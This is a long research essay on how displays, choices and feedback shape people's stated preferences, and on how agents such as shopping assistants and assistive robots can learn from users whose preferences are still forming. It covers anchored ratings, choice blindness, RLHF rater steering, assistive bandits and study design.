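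Collecting the answer before showing the suggestion is safer. The press release on the MovieLens experiments similarly recommends interfaces that let people concentrate on rating while ignoring predictions. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) looked for better displays because they worried that anchored ratings contaminate whatever the system learns next. In *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, Shahout and colleagues (2023) report that a redesigned rating interface substantially improved how people rated and reduced the inflation of item quality.

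### Examples that bring out unstated wishes

People leave preferences out when they have to state them in an empty box. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) gives the example of an air traveller who doesn't think to state a preference about where to change planes until the system proposes a change at an airport she dislikes. Her destination is the same, but seeing a route she dislikes shows her that she also has a preference about how she gets there.

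Critiquing recommenders build on this. Instead of asking for every preference in advance, they show options and let people object. One cycle for a flight might go like this:

1. The traveller says she wants to arrive by 3 pm and pay less than $300.
2. The system shows several flights that fit, and perhaps one or two that don't fit quite so well but would be the best choice if she turned out to care about something she hasn't mentioned, such as flying direct.
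3. She sees that the cheapest flight changes planes at the airport she dislikes, and adds a rule against it. She might also notice the direct flight and decide that it is worth another $40.
4. The system ranks the flights again with the added preferences. She can pick one or criticise the new list.

The suggestions in the second step affect what she learns. If the system showed only the flights that best matched her first two wishes, she might see five cheap flights through the same airport, learn that she dislikes that airport, and never find out that a direct flight costs $340.

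Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) define decision accuracy as the percentage of the time that people find their most preferred option when using a tool, and weigh it against the effort of searching. In user studies, suggestions chosen by looking one preference ahead, as in the second step, increased decision accuracy by up to 75%. That figure is from the most favourable comparison. If the increase is relative, it could be, for example, a rise from 40% of users finding their best option to 70%.

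The measure also assumes that each person has a best option before the search begins. This is reasonable for someone who always hated that airport. But if someone decides during the search that she likes direct flights, her best option has changed, and a high score could mean that the tool led her to both her choice and the standard she judged it by.

People seem to decide better when they raise their own objections than when they pick from a list. In Chen and Pu's *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, participants used one system that let them criticise an example however they liked and another that proposed critiques to choose from. They made more accurate decisions with the first, and with less mental effort. This fits the idea that a list of objections steers people toward the ones on it, though the systems were different products and other features may have contributed. Participants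 were also more likely to be confident in the choices they made with the first system, but confidence is weak evidence, as Hoeffler and Ariely's easy-choice group showed.

Unlike an anchor, an example gives the traveller something to react to without supplying her answer, but the difference is one of degree. If every flight on the screen costs about $400, then $340 starts to look cheap, and Szymanski and colleagues' experts picked up several requirements from whatever answers they were shown. In *Rating Support Interfaces to Improve User Experience and Recommender Accuracy*, Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues (2013) found that people rated more consistently when they saw exemplars, which relate a new rating to their earlier ones. These exemplars pull a person toward her own past answers rather than the system's guess, but if an anchor influenced those answers, her new ratings will be consistent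 with them and still wrong.

### Comparing an agent's routes

The recommender studies can't fully separate a change in what people like from a change in what they report, because nobody knows how much a viewer really enjoyed the comedy. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by telling people what to want. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's comparisons between examples of its behaviour. Participants learned the reward function, which set how a delivery vehicle on a grid earned and lost points, passed comprehension checks, and then compared pairs of short routes. Since the researchers fixed the reward function, any difference between the groups should come mostly from how people used it to compare routes.

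There are at least two sensible ways to do that. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. On route A, the vehicle makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. On route B, it makes three moves straight toward the destination.

- Counting only the points earned so far, called the partial return, A scores −3 + 2 = −1 and B scores −3. A wins.
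- Regret measures how much worse a route is than the best possible play. From the start, the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. After route A the vehicle is nine moves away and can finish with −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, a regret of 4. After route B it can still finish with 44, a regret of 0. B wins.

A learning algorithm has to assume that people answer in one of these ways, and it will misread them if it assumes wrongly. Algorithms usually assume partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the assumption, using three kinds of intervention. The table gives the share of answers that each rule predicted correctly, without the intervention and with it:

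| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant number beside each route | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to use the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training on the vehicle, then testing on a different task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The display experiment is the most useful here. It had about 40 people in each group, and everyone answered the same question ("Which shows better behavior?"). No one told participants to use the numbers, but the numbers shifted their answers by about 20 percentage points toward regret and 27 toward partial return. An agent that shows "saves 4 minutes" beside one of two plans could similarly shift which plan people say they prefer.

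The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and their statistical tests treat hundreds of answers from those few people as separate observations. Some also changed the question. After training in partial return, participants chose the path with "the highest score so far" instead of the one they preferred, so a correct answer was closer to arithmetic than to a preference. Of the two rewordings of "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made a significant difference, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not. In a follow-up with ten people per group and some randomness in the vehicle's movements, a question designed to favour one rule significantly moved answers toward a different one.

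Trained participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught. Ratings averaged 6.3 out of 7 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People can evidently answer by a rule they accept only about half the time. Without any intervention, regret predicted participants' answers better than partial return in every experiment in the table, so teaching partial return moved people away from how they would naturally judge routes.

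Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this as a tool for alignment, since it makes answers easier for an algorithm to interpret. In most of their tests, it led to better learned reward functions, but training in partial return produced poor ones when the test used the same task. A larger problem is that they could check the results only because they had written the true reward function themselves, which the designers of a household robot can't do. An interface that makes people conform to the designers' assumption would do so just as well if the assumption were wrong.

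People may also tailor their answers to the machine even when the interface doesn't prompt them to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed their responses would train a system sometimes went against their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should have. A shopper who knows that her agent learns from her might reject a purchase she doesn't mind in order to teach it to be careful.

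### How people want the recommender itself to work

Physical robots might influence people's preferences more than a number on a screen does. In *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, a short paper with no new experiment, Franklin and Ashton (2022) cite research in which people changed their first answers to match those of a group of robots, and followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet. They argue that a robot that adapts to someone's preferences will change her behaviour and therefore her preferences too. But a change in behaviour doesn't always change preferences. A person who steps aside whenever the robot vacuum comes past may still wish it would go around her.

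There is very little research on whether displays change what people want from a system's procedure, as opposed to its output. The MovieLens experiments touch on procedure, since members tried three rating scales and preferred finer ones to a thumbs up or down. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment by Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen on ways of ranking posts. Participants viewed personalised, engagement-based feeds positively, although these feeds tended to leave them with less accurate beliefs. This suggests that people can approve of how a system works without noticing how it affects their judgement, though the result concerns beliefs rather than preferences.

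*Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* comes closest to the shopper's situation because it let people choose how their recommender worked and see the results. A quarter of users tried switching algorithms. Most of them switched only a few times before staying with one, and they chose the two personalised methods, matrix factorisation and item-item collaborative filtering, much more often than a plain average of everyone's ratings. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those differences did not directly predict which one a person chose. Users who stopped switching might have found the method they wanted or grown used to whichever one was on.

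## Telling a changed preference from a measurement error

People sometimes give different answers to the same question even when they have seen nothing new. Suppose a shopper wants her agent to ask before every purchase, and this never changes. Each time a survey asks about it, she has an 80% chance of reporting her preference correctly, whatever she said last time. Otherwise she misreads the question or clicks too fast. Two reports disagree if she gets the first right and the second wrong, or the reverse:

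0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Suppose users choose between two procedures before and after watching an agent, and each answer independently matches their true preference 80% of the time. If nobody's preference changed, 32% of users would still give two different answers (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If everyone's preference reversed, 68% would (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If 40% of users actually give different answers, and c is the share whose preference reversed, then 0.32(1 − c) + 0.68c = 0.40, and c is about 22%. To do this calculation, researchers need to know how reliable the answers are, which they can estimate by asking the question twice before users watch the agent.

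Across a whole group these errors cancel, because as many answers flip from yes to no as from no to yes. They stop cancelling when researchers sort people by one of the answers. Imagine 100 shoppers, half of whom want confirmation. On average, 50 say they do, but 10 of those answers are mistakes. If a company follows up with only those 50, 16 will now say no, and about a third of the users who wanted confirmation will seem to have changed their minds. The company won't see the 16 other people whose answers changed from no to yes.

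### Finding change in fixed preferences

A similar difficulty in telling changed preferences from measurement error went largely unnoticed for half a century in research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Researchers call the sum of these two changes the spread. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people relieve by revising their opinions. If that is right, a user's preferences could shift each time she decides between two closely matched options for her agent.

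Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the experiment would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences moved. Their argument works like this, with invented numbers:

1. Ratings are noisy. On a 10-point scale, the shopper's real liking is 7.4 for confirmation by text message and 6.6 for a daily summary, but on the first day she rates both 7.
2. Her choice depends on her real liking, though not perfectly. She picks text messages 80% of the time.
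3. The researchers label whichever option she picks as "chosen". The label therefore contains information about her real liking that the first ratings missed.
4. Her second ratings average 7.4 and 6.6. If she picked text messages, the chosen option has gone up by 0.4 and the rejected one down by 0.4, a spread of 0.8. If she picked the summary, the spread is −0.8.

The average spread is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 points, although her liking for both options stayed the same throughout.

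Comparing hard choices with easy ones can't distinguish a changed preference from a measurement error. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found that ratings of the chosen and rejected options clearly spread apart after hard choices but barely did after easy ones, because an easy choice adds little information to the first ratings. Dissonance theory, which holds that choosing changes preferences, predicts the same pattern.

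Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) shows that the proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. One doubtful step is the assumption that a gap between two items in the first rating will be as large, on average, in the second. Because noise helped create that gap, the gap should tend to shrink. The example above avoids this problem because the two options start with equal ratings.

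The experiments don't depend on the proof. In the first, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice between the two rankings, and their spread averaged 2.20 places. The other half chose only after the second ranking, so the choice couldn't have caused their spread, but it still averaged 1.75 places. In a second experiment, with 100 students who knew they would receive the print they chose, the spread averaged 1.94 places for those who chose between rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterward, a difference just short of significance (p = .06). The rankings were also about as unreliable as the argument requires. In the first experiment, 23% of students reversed the order of the two prints within a single session, which is what fixed preferences would produce if each ranking put the two prints in the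 right order about 87% of the time.

### What the corrected experiments found

Later studies removed the artifact in several ways. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations that were supposedly shown too briefly to see. The screen actually showed nonsense, so the choices could not reflect what people already liked. Ratings still rose for the destinations people believed they had picked, but not when a computer made the choice for them.

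Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no sign that publication bias explained it. Choosing does seem to change ratings, but by less than psychologists once thought.

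Making a choice may not change what people choose later when money is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, randomly gave people a first set of choices in which a target lottery was either obviously better or obviously worse than the alternative. Everyone then chose between the target lotteries and new ones, and the researchers paid out one of their choices. The 298 people who had first chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 times for the 288 who had first rejected them. The first choices involved no trade-off, so the result doesn't contradict the studies of difficult choices. But it suggests that approving a string of obviously sensible purchases won't, by itself, change a shopper's preferences much.

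### Why people's explanations are weak evidence

People's explanations for why they changed their minds may not be reliable evidence that they did. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned later. When they didn't notice, they generally explained the choice they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as they gave for real ones. Some praised features found only in the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

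Wu (2026) found the same thing in *Aligning to Illusions*, where 50 people compared AI-written answers. The page asking for their reasons sometimes showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

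Some of these people probably noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that participants' pupils widened on swapped trials even when they reported nothing, although Johansson and colleagues had earlier described unpublished data showing no such response. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer crash in an experiment with 77 students, reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. When the man who came to fix the computer seemed incompetent, 44% of students reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent and 13% when there was no crash. But politeness and trust in the experimenter can't explain every unreported swap, because *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports that people accept some swaps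 even when told to look for them.

A false record can also affect later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people saw the same pairs of faces a second time. They repeated their original choice for 93% of the unswapped pairs but only 57% of the swapped ones. The researchers decided which pairs to swap, so Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply. A second experiment suggested that the extra time people spent looking at the rejected face was not the main cause, but it had only 20 people in each group.

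Suppose an agent's log wrongly shows that the shopper chose a $40 threshold, and the agent asks her why. She may give a sensible reason and then be more likely to choose $40 next time. Her explanation is therefore weak evidence that she changed her mind, or of why. It can still reveal a condition the agent can check, for instance that she was travelling that week. It is safer to ask what she wants now before showing her the recorded choice.

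### Which comparisons help

To show that watching an agent changed a preference, researchers need to know what would have happened without the watching. Each of these designs supplies part of the answer:

| Design | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same people before and after, no control group | Differences between the people in two groups | Noise, repeated questions and outside events |
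| Another group answers twice without watching | Noise, repeated questions and outside events | Whether people learned something or leaned toward this agent |
| Another group watches a different agent | A change that any agent would have caused | Whether the two agents taught people different things |
| Half see the agents in the opposite order | An advantage for whichever agent came first or last | Effects that both agents share |
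| Delayed retest | Shifts that soon fade | Lasting influence, and events during the delay |
| Answers with real consequences | Careless or flattering answers | Mistakes people make even when they care |

The control group must also be comparable in timing. Izuma and Murayama criticise a study that retested people after three years because people made the control choices three years after the real ones, so the two sets may have differed in how noisy they were. The five-week and three-week robot studies had no control group.

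A much larger study of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, didn't either. In *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (Park, Van de Zande and colleagues, 2026), 753 visitors to an exhibit in a US shopping mall filled in short surveys before and after driving the robot around a mock factory, home, hospital or disaster site. Half of them drove for three and a half minutes or less. Their average comfort at the idea of meeting a robot rose by 0.19 to 0.46 on a 5-point scale, depending on the place they were asked to imagine. Their ratings of how well the robot would work there rose by 0.08 to 0.33.

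Random errors would largely cancel across 753 people, so something probably pushed the answers up. But everyone drove, so the study can't separate the effect of driving from that of answering the same questions twice within minutes, or of wanting to please the staff. Good mood could also have raised the answers, since 74% said they felt excited afterwards. Comfort also rose for places that people hadn't driven in, which could mean that they had learned something general about robots or that they were enjoying themselves. The four mock sites only allowed comparisons between kinds of driving. Park and colleagues could have added a comparison with not driving by having a random half of the visitors take both surveys before they drove, much as Chen and Risen had half their students choose last.

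A side check in the study comes closer to measuring the effect of watching. Some visitors had seen other people drive before they took the first survey, and their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. However, nobody had assigned them to watch, and the survey asked about comfort and suitability, which aren't procedural preferences. A visitor could feel more at ease about robots in hospitals and still want them to stay two metres away.

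### An experiment with a shopping agent

A better test could track one procedural preference, the price above which a shopping agent must ask before buying. It would need two agents with the same shopping list, a cautious one that asks before buying anything over $10 and a bold one that asks only above $60.

1. Before using an agent, everyone types their preferred threshold into an empty box, and does so again the next day. The difference between the two answers measures the noise.
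2. For four weeks, the agents shop with money that participants would otherwise keep. One group has the cautious agent for three weeks and the bold one for one week, and another has the reverse. In each group, the single week comes first for half the people and last for the rest. A third group has no agent and only answers the questions.
3. After the four weeks, everyone states a threshold again. They also say how many times a week an agent should ask them, which the researchers convert into a threshold using the prices on the list. Everyone answers both questions once more eight weeks later, having used no agent in between.
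4. The researchers then draw one of each person's answers at random, and an agent follows it for a month with $200 of that person's money.

Both groups need to try both agents, because people learn about interruptions from the cautious one and about unwanted purchases from the bold one. If each group saw only one agent, their answers could differ just because they had learned different things.

Suppose the first answers average $15. If there is only noise, the averages stay near $15 in all three groups, and individual answers vary no more than they did between the first two days. The other explanations predict different results for the two groups with agents:

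| | Discovery | Construction | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | About $30 in both groups | Higher if the bold agent came last, whichever agent people had for longer | About $20 after mostly the cautious agent and $40 after mostly the bold one |
| Two ways of asking | Similar thresholds | Different thresholds | The same gap between groups either way |
| Eight weeks later | Each person stays near their own four-week answer | Averages return toward $15 | The gap remains, perhaps smaller |

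The results would probably be mixed. If the groups ended up at $27 and $33, for example, most of the rise would be common to both, with a smaller shift toward the agent each group had used for longer. Even a lasting rise in both groups wouldn't prove that people had discovered a preference they already had, because using any competent agent for a month might create a taste for being left alone.

If thresholds vary between people with a standard deviation of $20, the researchers would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $5 difference. Three groups would require roughly 750 people, about as many as drove Spot.

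## Learning from a person who is still learning what they want

An experiment with 750 people can help distinguish discovered preferences from acquired ones, but a shopping agent has only one user and must buy her groceries today. It has to act on her requests while she is still finding out which ones she will stand by. Most methods for learning preferences don't account for this. They assume that a person's choices are slightly noisy but follow a fixed reward function that she already knows.

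### The standard choice model

The usual formula gives the probability that a person picks option a:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / (exp(βR(a)) + exp(βR(b)) + …)

R(a) is the reward she gets from option a, the sum covers all the options, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one. Software uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that make her observed choices most likely. The software that weighted traffic rules in the factory experiment made the stricter assumption that people never choose a worse option by mistake.

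Suppose the shopper's agent asks before every purchase under procedure A, and buys freely and sends a summary each evening under procedure B. The agent knows that one procedure is worth 2 points more to her than the other, but not which, and β is 1. According to the formula, she requests A 88% of the time if she prefers it and 12% of the time if she prefers B. Each request for A therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers A by about 7.4, and three weekly requests raise those odds from even to about 400 to 1.

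But perhaps A was just the agent's default, and she asks for it because it is the only procedure she knows. She would then have made the same three requests whichever procedure suited her better, so the odds should still be even. If she hears about B in the fourth week and asks for it, an agent using the standard formula still puts the odds at about 55 to 1 in favour of A, and it needs two more requests for B to get back to even.

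An agent can avoid this error by keeping track of which procedures she has experienced. It usually can, since it carried them out.

### A robot that helps a learner

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, worked out what a robot should do for someone in this position. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the player has to divide her time between trying machines and sticking with the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

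1. The person names the option she wants, going by how earlier rounds turned out.
2. The robot sees her request and decides which option to carry out, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees what the robot did and how much she liked it. The robot never sees how much she liked it, only what she requests next.

The aim is to keep regret (lost reward) low over all the rounds.

If the person already knows what she likes and only occasionally requests the wrong procedure, the robot can simply carry out whichever one she has requested most often. When she requests the better of two procedures 80% of the time, the expected regret never exceeds five times the difference in value between them, however long they continue. For a player who has to learn the payouts, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically with time, whatever strategy she uses.

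The same "most-requested" robot can fail badly with a learner. Chan and colleagues proved this for a person who chooses between an option of known value and an uncertain one that may be better, and who always requests the one with the best average so far. After some bad luck with the uncertain option, she requests the known one. Once the robot also chooses the known option, she sees no new results that could change her mind, and each request adds to the robot's count, so they can stay with the known option forever even when the uncertain one is better.

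The robot can fix this by continuing to try both procedures. It might carry out B in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, try A on a similar schedule, and otherwise follow her most frequent request. These trials become rare enough that they barely lower the average result per round, but they never stop, so her averages for both procedures approach their true values. This works as long as she requests the option with the best average more often than any other.

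With procedures, though, the remedy can require the agent to break an instruction, which the mathematics doesn't account for. If a user has told an agent to ask before buying and it sometimes buys without asking, that is more serious than the mild nuisance of a robot overriding a request for one song in sixteen. Proposing a trial week of buying without asking would give her the same experience with her consent.

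### Does it help to model the learning?

Chan and colleagues then trained robots by simulation to help five kinds of learner, each over 50 rounds with four options. A round paid either one point or nothing. The table shows how many points the robot's help added or cost, depending on what the robot assumed about the person:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
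|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The right model helped everyone except the near-optimal planner, who had little to gain. The standard assumption, that the person already knew what she liked, usually did harm, but for the strategy in the fourth row it still beat no help at all. That exception matters because this strategy is the only one of the five that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour.

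Assuming the wrong learning strategy was also risky. The full results include 20 pairings in which the robot did this. It did better in 16 of them than when it assumed the person already knew what they wanted, but it left the person better off than having no help in only 9.

The person in the second row switches after every failure. She plays poorly alone because she abandons good options after one bad result, but with the robot's help her average regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. Her requests reveal the result of each previous round, since she repeats an option if it paid off and switches if it didn't. The robot can then use those results to weigh up the options for her. Across 12 strategies, the more the first five requests revealed about the best option, the lower the regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). A user who reacts plainly to each thing her agent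 tries may therefore be easier to help than one who quietly works out the best policy for herself.

In another version, the robot could either act by itself or let the person choose. The trained robots learned to try the options evenly so that the person could form an opinion, then watch what she chose, and then repeat their best guess at her favourite. Robots that assumed she already knew what she liked skipped the first stage.

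In a follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), the robot corrects for a person's tendency to avoid risky options. Whether this helps depends on whether the caution is a bias or a preference. Someone who wants confirmation prompts because she dreads one bad purchase might say that she wants to avoid the risk.

### What a learner's next move reveals

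Giles and Chan (2020) found in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that waiting for people to become experts before learning from them is not always best, even though early requests can be uninformative. In their simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, but the fruits are sometimes swapped. An observer sees the buttons and the fruit, and wants to know which fruit the person likes.

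Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 point and the other −1, with β = 1 and a 40% chance of a swap. An expert who likes apples knows that the apple button is worth 0.2 points on average and the banana button −0.2, so she presses the apple button only 60% of the time. Even if she presses it twice, the odds that she likes apples rise only to 2.2 to 1.

A beginner's first press is random and reveals nothing about her preference. Suppose it produces an apple. If she likes apples, she now values that button at 1 and the untried one at 0, and repeats her choice 73% of the time. If she prefers bananas, she repeats it only 27% of the time. Her second press alone therefore gives odds of 2.7 to 1 on which fruit she prefers. With a 50% chance of a swap, the expert's presses would reveal nothing, while the beginner's second press would be as informative as before. With a 10% chance, the expert's presses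 would reveal much more than the beginner's, since two presses of the apple button would give odds of about 25 to 1.

A learner can reveal more than an expert when choices are noisy and actions have unreliable results, because she reacts to what actually happened, while the expert reacts only to averages. The shopper's most useful request may be the one she makes soon after her agent first tries something new.

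Giles and Chan also simulated people moving around a five-by-five grid with a hole and two prize squares, each worth 0 to 4 points. That gives 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess is right 4% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumed that the person was already an expert gave the true reward function a probability of barely more than 4% after watching 181 attempts. Another observer knew that the person was learning but was wrong about one setting of her learning method. When the true value of that setting was 0.5, an observer who guessed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

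The opposite mistake was as damaging, because a robot that treated an expert as a learner also barely beat 4%. That mistake had been fairly harmless in the bandit simulations, where the robot still helped a knowledgeable person under four of the five learning models. Assuming that everyone is still learning is therefore not a safe default either. Treating a learner as an expert did the most harm in the learner's earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

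These studies used simple simulated people, and the bandit had no changing circumstances. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to situations that change as the person acts, and examines how much an observer can learn about her preferences. If the observer knows only that her average loss shrinks towards zero, he can learn only her best option. For example, a shopper who settles on evening summaries might make the same requests whether she found confirmation prompts nearly as good or unbearable. If the summaries stopped working, the agent could not tell from those requests whether prompts would be an acceptable second choice.

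The observer can learn more if her choices, including her slips, approach the standard formula as she learns. Her occasional requests for the other procedure then show how close the two are in value to her. If her requests end up split 88 to 12 and β is 1, the difference is 2 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this calculation, applied to her whole history, becomes accurate over time if she learns fast enough, because her early experiments make up a shrinking share of the total. It works less well for options she rarely picks, and the observer has to know β. The observer also only watches. If he were an agent that kept giving her procedure A, the influence of her early requests might never fade.

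### Praise that depends on what came before

People also guide agents by praising and criticising them. The same behaviour can earn praise or blame depending on what the agent did before, so a reaction is not simply a score for the behaviour itself. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog first made two trips in one of three ways: straight across the green squares ("bad"), around them by a detour ("alright"), or around them by the shortest path ("good"). On the third trip, every dog took the detour.

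People rated each step on a scale from −50, which meant a mild electric shock, to 50, which meant praise and treats. For the first step of the third trip, the average rating was 9.8 among people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. There is strong evidence that the first group differed from the other two. The evidence that its true average was above zero is weaker because it rests on a one-sided test.

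MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects advantage, the difference between the value of an action and the value of what the agent would normally do:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the agent's current behaviour

If crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 5 and the shortest path 8, the detour has an advantage of +3 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −3 for a good one. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the main effect, but it also predicts that the middle group would be roughly neutral, and that group was the harshest of the three. Perhaps those people were punishing the dog for failing to improve after two rounds of training.

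Feedback of this kind becomes outdated. Suppose the shopper's agent used to buy without asking and now asks about every purchase. In March she tells it "much better", and in May she complains about the questions. She may have wanted it to ask only about purchases over $30 all along. An agent that averages the two reactions will treat her as indifferent, and one that saves the praise as a permanent rule will keep asking about everything.

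People also tend to praise an agent less once it behaves well, which causes errors in software that treats praise as a fixed reward. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, an earlier method, on a small wheeled robot. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and then for driving forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, it stayed still. They rewarded it once for that, and it drove forward, because a single reward was less than the earlier burst and lowered its estimate of the value of staying. Their own method, COACH, makes an action more likely after any praise and less likely after any criticism. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the only trainer was one of the researchers.

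In the dog experiment, people saw poor, middling or good work and then judged the same third performance, which is nearly the design that Shankar and colleagues' study of criteria drift lacked. Those who had seen poor work were more lenient. But they were also training the dog, and a trainer may reward a mediocre step as encouragement without thinking it good.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) presents a newer method that tries to prevent outdated feedback from doing harm. Ji and Chen used ratings that 50 people had given continuously while agents learned three computer games, and found that similar behaviour often got very different ratings. They attribute this to raters' expectations rising during training, so wandering about earns praise early on and criticism later. Their plots fit that explanation, but would also fit raters not paying attention.

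Their solution is to compare ratings only within windows of ten, about five seconds of play, assuming that a person's standards stay the same for that long. Each window yields 45 comparisons, and ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as ties. Comparing only within windows discards the comparisons that would show a slow change in what someone wants. A five-second window is also far too short for an agent whose user reacts twice a week.

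### Preferences that switch

In other models, the reward function itself can change. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a driver with two modes, calm and rushed. She follows the standard choice formula in both, but each mode has its own reward function, and events on the road can switch her from one to the other. Suppose a calm driver normally has an 80% chance of staying calm, and another car cuts in front of her, which suits the rushed mode nine times as well as the calm one. The model multiplies these factors, giving 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for calm and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for rushed, so the probability that she becomes rushed is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%.

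To learn both modes, the software shows a clip that sets the mood, offers a choice between two ways of continuing, and then offers another choice from where the first one led. An ordinary comparison would record the change of mood as noise. The method recovered the modes of simulated drivers, but in a study with ten people, the two modes it learned for each person were not significantly different. The study therefore provides little evidence that moods change what people want from a car, though they may.

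In the simplest switching models, the next mode depends only on the present one. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) points out that these models miss changes that build up with experience, such as fatigue or having had enough of something. A person who has grown tired of permission prompts by the fiftieth of the day has changed in this way.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) examines how many mistakes an agent makes when it acts on a remembered preference that may have changed. If a shopper's wishes change on day 31 and again on day 61, an agent that asks questions only when it is unsure can be wrong for 60 of the first 90 days, because it remains confident in the old preference and doesn't ask. An agent that accepts a correction after each mistake is wrong on two of those days. In general, such corrections make mistakes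 grow in proportion to the number of preference changes rather than to the time elapsed.

That result assumes that she corrects every mistake and that her corrections are all accurate. If one correction in five is a slip, the agent will adopt the slips too. A correction also doesn't always mean that a preference has changed. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user who likes Coke is given one when she is sleepy and says she prefers tea at such times. Like Aunt Mery's, her preference had an unspoken condition, and she may still want Coke in the afternoon.

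### A true reward waiting to be found

Both the assistive bandit and the models of learning demonstrators assume that the person has a true reward function from the start, which she doesn't know but gets closer to with each experience. This is the discovered preference hypothesis in mathematical form. It fits a shopper who finds out that she never minded small purchases going through, but it fits constructed preferences poorly. If her opinion of evening summaries depends on whether she tried them before or after the prompts, her averages have no single value to approach, and the proofs that the robot will find her best option no longer apply.

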